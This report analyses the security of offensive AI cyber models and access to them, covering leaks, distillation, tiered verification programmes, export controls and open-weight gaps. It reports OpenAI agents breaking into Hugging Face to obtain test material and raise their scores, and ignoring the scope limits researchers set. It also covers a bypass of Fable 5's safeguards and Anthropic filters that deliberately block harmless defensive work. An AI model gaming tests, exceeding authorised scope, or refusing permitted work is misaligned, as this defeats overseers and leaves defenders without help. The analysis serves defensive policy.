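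Fussell expects AI to upset that balance. Attackers used to need time and skill to turn a published description into a working attack, which gave defenders time to prepare. A language model trained on the same description can shorten that delay. Fussell therefore expects the most advanced work to move into private groups, which would make things harder for newcomers and for defenders who build their detection rules from public research. This is a practitioner's forecast, not a measurement, but it applies especially to trajectories, which a developer can train on almost unchanged.

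Attackers have reportedly already taken an interest in AI testing tools published for defenders. In September 2025 the security company Check Point described criminals discussing the use of HexStrike AI, an open-source tool, against newly disclosed flaws. In early 2026 Amazon reported that an attacker using commercial AI services had compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, and the security company Team Cymru linked the same attacker to CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing tool. Because both tools were public, attackers could simply download them. The discussions of HexStrike AI are evidence of interest rather than damage, and the link to CyberStrikeAI doesn't establish how much that tool contributed to the attacks.

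### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

An outsider can also use a restricted model without obtaining its weights. A small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day in April 2026 that Anthropic announced its limited release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials that the group could use. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) wrote that the group still had access then.

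The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source also said the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim of harmless use rests largely on a source familiar with the group, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's usage records would be.

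This was much less serious than a theft of the weights, because Anthropic could cut off the group's access and might be able to reconstruct what it had done. But although the release was limited to selected partners, people outside the programme got access to the model within a day. The group also used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data. Leaked details that seem minor can later help someone find a more valuable target.

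### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's skill by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude without permission. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

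Anthropic says it is highly confident in these attributions, which rest on account records, internet addresses and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Anthropic competes with them and uses the episode to argue for export controls on AI chips, so it has an interest in how readers see the episode.

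The campaigns targeted reasoning, tool use and coding, and Anthropic does not list cyber security among the skills they sought. But Anthropic believes its own models' attack skill comes mostly from general ability in coding and reasoning. If that is right, a competitor who copies those abilities may get some attack skill with them. Anthropic also warns that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

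The company's countermeasures include classifiers that look for suspicious use, tools that detect coordinated accounts, and sharing technical evidence with other companies. It has also tightened identity checks for education accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which the people behind the fraudulent accounts had exploited most often. A developer that gives security researchers more freedom therefore has to consider that some applicants may be trying to collect training data.

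This kind of detection relies on volume. The campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, and Anthropic says a typical request might look harmless by itself. It noticed the pattern when similar requests arrived tens of thousands of times. Someone who wanted one narrow skill might need far fewer requests, since CTF-Dojo improved its models with only 486 successful trajectories. A trajectory contains many exchanges, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a few hundred good attack trajectories could probably get past a filter designed to catch millions of requests. For a model with attack training, limiting who can see complete trajectories would be safer than relying on spotting unusual traffic.

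### Two security failures that apparently spared the weights

In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached data in the sales, personnel and IT systems, including salary details and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that Cathedral had overstated the risk. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed off the access the same day. Anthropic also said that nobody had reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

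If Anthropic's account is right, keeping the weights apart from ordinary office systems worked, but this was a weak test because the published accounts don't show that the agents tried to reach the weights. The contractor in the hospital example may have no such separation, since a small company could easily keep its checkpoints on the same storage as its invoices.

In the other case, TechSpot reported in October that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer on the 9th for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Whatever the court decides, people with legitimate access can get past controls designed to keep strangers out.

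### Protecting weights and smaller files

AI companies usually tie their strongest protections to what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes two thresholds that most of its members share in some form. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can complete an attack without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities as a major warning sign.

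These thresholds are poorly suited to the risk of theft. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they mostly concern unskilled attackers and generally don't cover highly skilled, well-funded groups. But such a group stole FireEye's tools, and such groups would be the most likely to steal weights. The thresholds also apply only to models, so the hospital's red agent could fall below every threshold while the contractor's disk held an exploit that works on thousands of infusion pumps.

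Large models have one natural protection, which is their size. A file of S bytes takes

t = 8S / r

seconds to copy over a connection that carries r bits per second. Suppose that the contractor's red agent has 32 billion weights and each takes up two bytes, so that a checkpoint is 64 gigabytes. At 100 million bits per second, a thief could copy it in about 85 minutes. If the contractor limits outgoing traffic from that storage to 1 million bits per second, the same copy takes almost six days, which gives the contractor a much better chance of noticing. Anthropic described a limit of this kind in May 2025, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

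The same limit does almost nothing for smaller files. Five hundred trajectories of 100 kilobytes each come to 50 megabytes, which would leave in under seven minutes. An exploit or a network map could go in less than a second. The contractor therefore needs different protections for different artefacts:

| Artefact | Likely route to an attacker | Most useful protection | What can be done after a leak |
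| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red agent's weights | Stolen login, insider, or someone training on its outputs | Few copies, slow outgoing connections, approval by two people | Very little; warn others what the model can do |
| Trajectories | Shared storage, publication, or a tester's records | Encryption, few readers, early deletion | Publish detection rules |
| Exploits | The same storage, or a report sent to the wrong person | Deletion once a repair has passed its tests | Publish detection rules and urge organisations to install fixes |
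| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | The same storage, or careless disclosure | Prompt private reports to maintainers | Speed up the fix and warn users |
| Scenario | The contractor's files, or the hospital's own | Invented passwords and altered addresses | Change the real network's settings and credentials |

Keeping fewer copies is probably the cheapest of these measures. The contractor may need only one or two of its 28 red checkpoints and can delete the rest during training, which would spare it a search like OpenAI's.

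The contractor should report each undisclosed vulnerability as soon as it has confirmed it, without waiting for training to finish. Reporting gives more people access to the details, so the contractor should use a private channel, as the AI Cyber Challenge's organisers did.

### Whether a leaked artefact has been used in an attack

No public case appears to show an attacker using a leaked artefact of defensive AI training. The group with access to Mythos Preview reportedly used it to build websites, and the tools that criminals discussed or used were already public. The break-in at Hugging Face is perhaps the closest case, but OpenAI's agents were trying to get material from a test of attack skill to improve their scores, not to attack someone else.

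The value of this silence depends on how likely such an attack would be to become public. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone puts the chance that it has already happened at p, and that the public would have heard about it with probability d. After hearing nothing, the chance should fall to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 20 per cent and d is 80 per cent, the probability is about 5 per cent. If d is 10 per cent, the probability is still more than 18 per cent, so seeing no sign of copying has barely lowered it.

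For stolen weights, d is probably low. The owner may not notice the copy, the thief has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim of an attack usually can't tell which model helped write it. Even Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents. Exploits are easier to trace, because investigators can compare the code from an attack with the code on a contractor's disk, if the contractor has kept a record of what was there and will share it.

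## Deciding who may use the trained models

Even a developer that keeps its model files secure has to decide who may use the model. Refusing every request that might help an attacker would also block defenders, who often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who wants to break into a company that uses it.

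Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how little the wording helps:

odds of an attacker after the request = odds before × P(request | attacker) / P(request | defender)

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to make a given request, its content doesn't help the developer tell them apart, so the developer has to find out who is asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 people who make the request is an attacker, and that an identity check turns away 95 per cent of attackers and 20 per cent of defenders. The share of attackers among those who pass falls to about one in 16,000, but a fifth of the defenders lose access.

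Some requests reveal their purpose. In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic separated "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities. It blocked both by default, but defenders could apply to have the second kind unblocked.

### OpenAI's approved users

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Users who verify their identity can do riskier security work with less interference from that model's refusals and automated monitors. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Approved users still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

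GPT-5.5-Cyber was one of the more permissive models. Its first version mainly refused less often, while the June update was also meant to be more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym, against about 26 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference was less than four points on CyberGym, which only requires a model to trigger a flaw. The special version therefore improved most at exploiting flaws, the stage attackers care about most, although fewer refusals may explain part of the difference. OpenAI advised most defenders to start with the ordinary model and kept GPT-5.5-Cyber for verified users whose work required it, with closer monitoring and review.

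By August, OpenAI had added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Members of Red, the higher tier, must use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication (TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*), but they don't automatically get the newest model. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to only a small number of approved customers because of concern that it could be misused.

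Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same agent software. OpenAI rates the new model's cyber skill as Critical, one level above the High rating it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, a kind of limit that OpenAI's agents had ignored in July.

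### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started with a short list of partners. Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview, gave access mostly to large technology and security companies. In the same month, April 2026, Anthropic opened a Cyber Verification Program for users of Opus 4.7, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes. Any security professional with a legitimate need could apply. Since October the programme has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

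| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, adversary emulation, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations with teams that mainly do offensive work | Organisations with authority to test such systems |
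| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these controls include background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants for that tier also need evidence of their work, such as an accreditation, professional certificates or a redacted test report.

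Anthropic retains data from the programme's users to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

The hospital from the earlier example could probably get Defense Access. Its contractor would need Red Team Access for adversary emulation. A small firm without accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work. It would also need separate approval to work for the hospital, and the hospital could then receive only finished results that the contractor's staff had reviewed. These rules seem reasonable, but they favour established firms.

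Access programmes check the account holder more thoroughly than the person using the account. In April, outsiders used a contractor's credentials to reach Mythos Preview. Short-lived keys and stronger logins should make this harder, though they don't stop an approved employee from sharing access on purpose.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong filters, to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer filters, to selected partners. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient to release such a model publicly, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

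The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. When Fable's filters flag a cyber security request, most Claude applications pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programme.

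This arrangement lets Anthropic sell a very capable model without first removing its attack skill, but anyone who stole the weights would get that skill without the filters.

A restricted model's lead over general models also doesn't last long. On CyScenarioBench, the general model Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent without safeguards. That was higher than the older restricted model, Mythos 5.1, at 61.7 per cent, though lower than its successor, Mythos 5.2, at 76.3 per cent. Anthropic now applies the three tiers to its Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. This makes sense because the restrictions should apply to the kind of work, whichever model can do it.

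### Flaws fixed and work blocked

The clearest published benefit of a restricted model comes from GPT-6 Cyber. Bot Mutiny reports that the model found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

By June, OpenAI's code-scanning tool, Codex Security, had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed, while an automatic check had counted more than 500,000 as fixed. The smaller figure is more trustworthy, but neither shows how many of the flaws were serious. The tool is also more widely available than the restricted models, so its results are weak evidence of whether those models are worth the risk.

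The harm that access restrictions do to legitimate users is harder to measure. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Claude blocked a security practitioner's legitimate work. Anthropic approved the practitioner's application a few days later. A delay of that length is a serious problem for somebody dealing with a break-in, though only a minor nuisance for a planned project.

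Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately blocks many harmless requests. Anthropic sets its filters to stop anything that doesn't look clearly safe, and gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model. It argues that accepting these errors allows it to make the model's other abilities widely available, and it promises to reduce them. It hasn't said what share of defensive requests the filters stop, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off is justified.

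Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, thinks it is too high. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that the filters interrupt coding and debugging requests, which are the daily work of defence. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so those that most need AI's help will be left behind. Anthropic has since created the three tiers, which opened Mythos models to individuals with Defense Access, so her complaint about qualification is weaker now, at least for defenders who know the programme exists and have time to apply.

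Large institutions got access first. Becker's Hospital Review reported that leaders of American health systems were hoping to join Glasswing while technology and security companies were already using it. Confidentiality agreements initially limited what those companies could share. Anthropic said that the partners had asked for confidentiality and that it had since changed the agreements to let them share important findings outside the programme.

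OpenAI says that advanced defensive tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Its partner programme lets security companies build GPT-5.5 into products for customers who have no direct access to the model. OpenAI also pays researchers to help open-source maintainers, and more than 30 projects had agreed to take part by June. The researchers check each report and patch before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI says defenders now struggle more with repairing flaws than with finding them, so this help may do more for small projects than access alone would.

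How much a small organisation gains without access to the models depends on where its weaknesses are. A hospital that uses Firefox benefits from all 81 repairs once it installs them, but nobody at OpenAI or Mozilla will find the forgotten account on its records server. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that smaller organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented staff. After reviewing nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. Restricted access could well make browsers much safer while doing little for a hospital's badly configured server.

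### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments had tried to restrict attack tools long before these programmes existed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than forty countries coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its controls in 2013. Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the rules for the United States, explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the wording was too broad. People reporting vulnerabilities or responding to attacks could have needed an export licence before sending urgent technical details abroad.

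After years of work, the negotiators won exemptions for defensive activity. The exemptions depend on what the sender is doing, since the same exploit could go to a software maker to fix the flaw or to a spy agency to use it. The developers similarly sort uses as well as users. Sorting by use is harder with a general AI model, because nobody knows at release what each user will do with it.

### The June 2026 order

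On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model. The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access anywhere in the world without permission, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

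The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave this risk as the reason. But the letter didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible, and it applied to citizens of every foreign country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

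Accounts differ on what prompted the letter. Anthropic says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a much more serious failure, in which Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the stronger model.

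Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, supports the milder account. She says the researchers asked the models to repair faulty code, then took several manual steps to turn the results into tests of the repairs. She considers that ordinary defensive work. Her account and Anthropic's are more specific than the administration's, and other researchers could check the claim about weaker models. However, Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, and the Commerce Department has published no technical assessment.

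Four members of Congress from both parties asked for one in a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which also asked whether other models, including those that can be downloaded, had the same capability. In July, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

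It isn't clear that the department had the power to issue the order. The department regularly sends individual companies such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights. Mayer Brown notes that three opinions the department published between 2009 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control.

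The government could reply that users can copy a model's skill through its answers. *Harvard Law Review* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations' rule on foreigners inside the country excludes compiled programs, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. A company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

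The Trump administration lifted its export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in two steps. A letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls after a new risk evaluation (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

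By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless coding requests more often. Defenders lost the newest models for nearly three weeks, and the public version they got back was less useful to them. Attackers lost very little if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work.

Anthropic has since proposed that the industry grade such bypasses by how much capability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them, and how easy they are to find. A shared scale would give governments a better basis for deciding when to act. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on how much capability it unlocked.

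### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, an executive order set up a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government on releases. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) explains that the government asks for access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The article nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

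The events of that summer support this view. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before release and, at the government's request, initially limited the model to a small group of partners. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Anthropic promised officials early access to its models and their safeguards. Neither company was legally required to agree, but both had just seen the government take a product off the market overnight.

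Early testing by officials could reveal a weak safeguard before the public gets the model, which is better than withdrawing the model afterwards. But outsiders cannot tell what standard a model has to meet. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The hospital's contractor, for example, doesn't need approval from OpenAI or Anthropic for its red agent, which started as an open-weight model. Restricting the best closed models therefore only gives defenders time to prepare, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, and how much time depends on how far behind the open models are.

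| Measurement | Open model | Gap to closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and combines scores from many tests. The newest measurement is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than the older ones, though neither model completed the hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Kimi's weights became public five months later, in November. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

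The gap may be larger for writing exploits. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the previous Kimi model gained full control of the target program in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. The same Kimi model completed a simulated company takeover once in ten attempts. A model can therefore be fairly good at moving through a weak network but poor at building new exploits, and the December ranges don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has closed the gap in exploit writing.

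Moussouris argues that restrictions don't slow attackers who can use open and foreign models. That is true of skills the open models already have, but for newer skills, the five months before a comparable open model appears are long enough to repair a lot of software, though not all of it. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in an infusion pump on the day of its release, and the manufacturer takes a month to fix it. A hospital that installs the fix within a week is safe from that flaw almost four months before the open model appears, but one that needs six months to install it is still exposed for two months afterwards.
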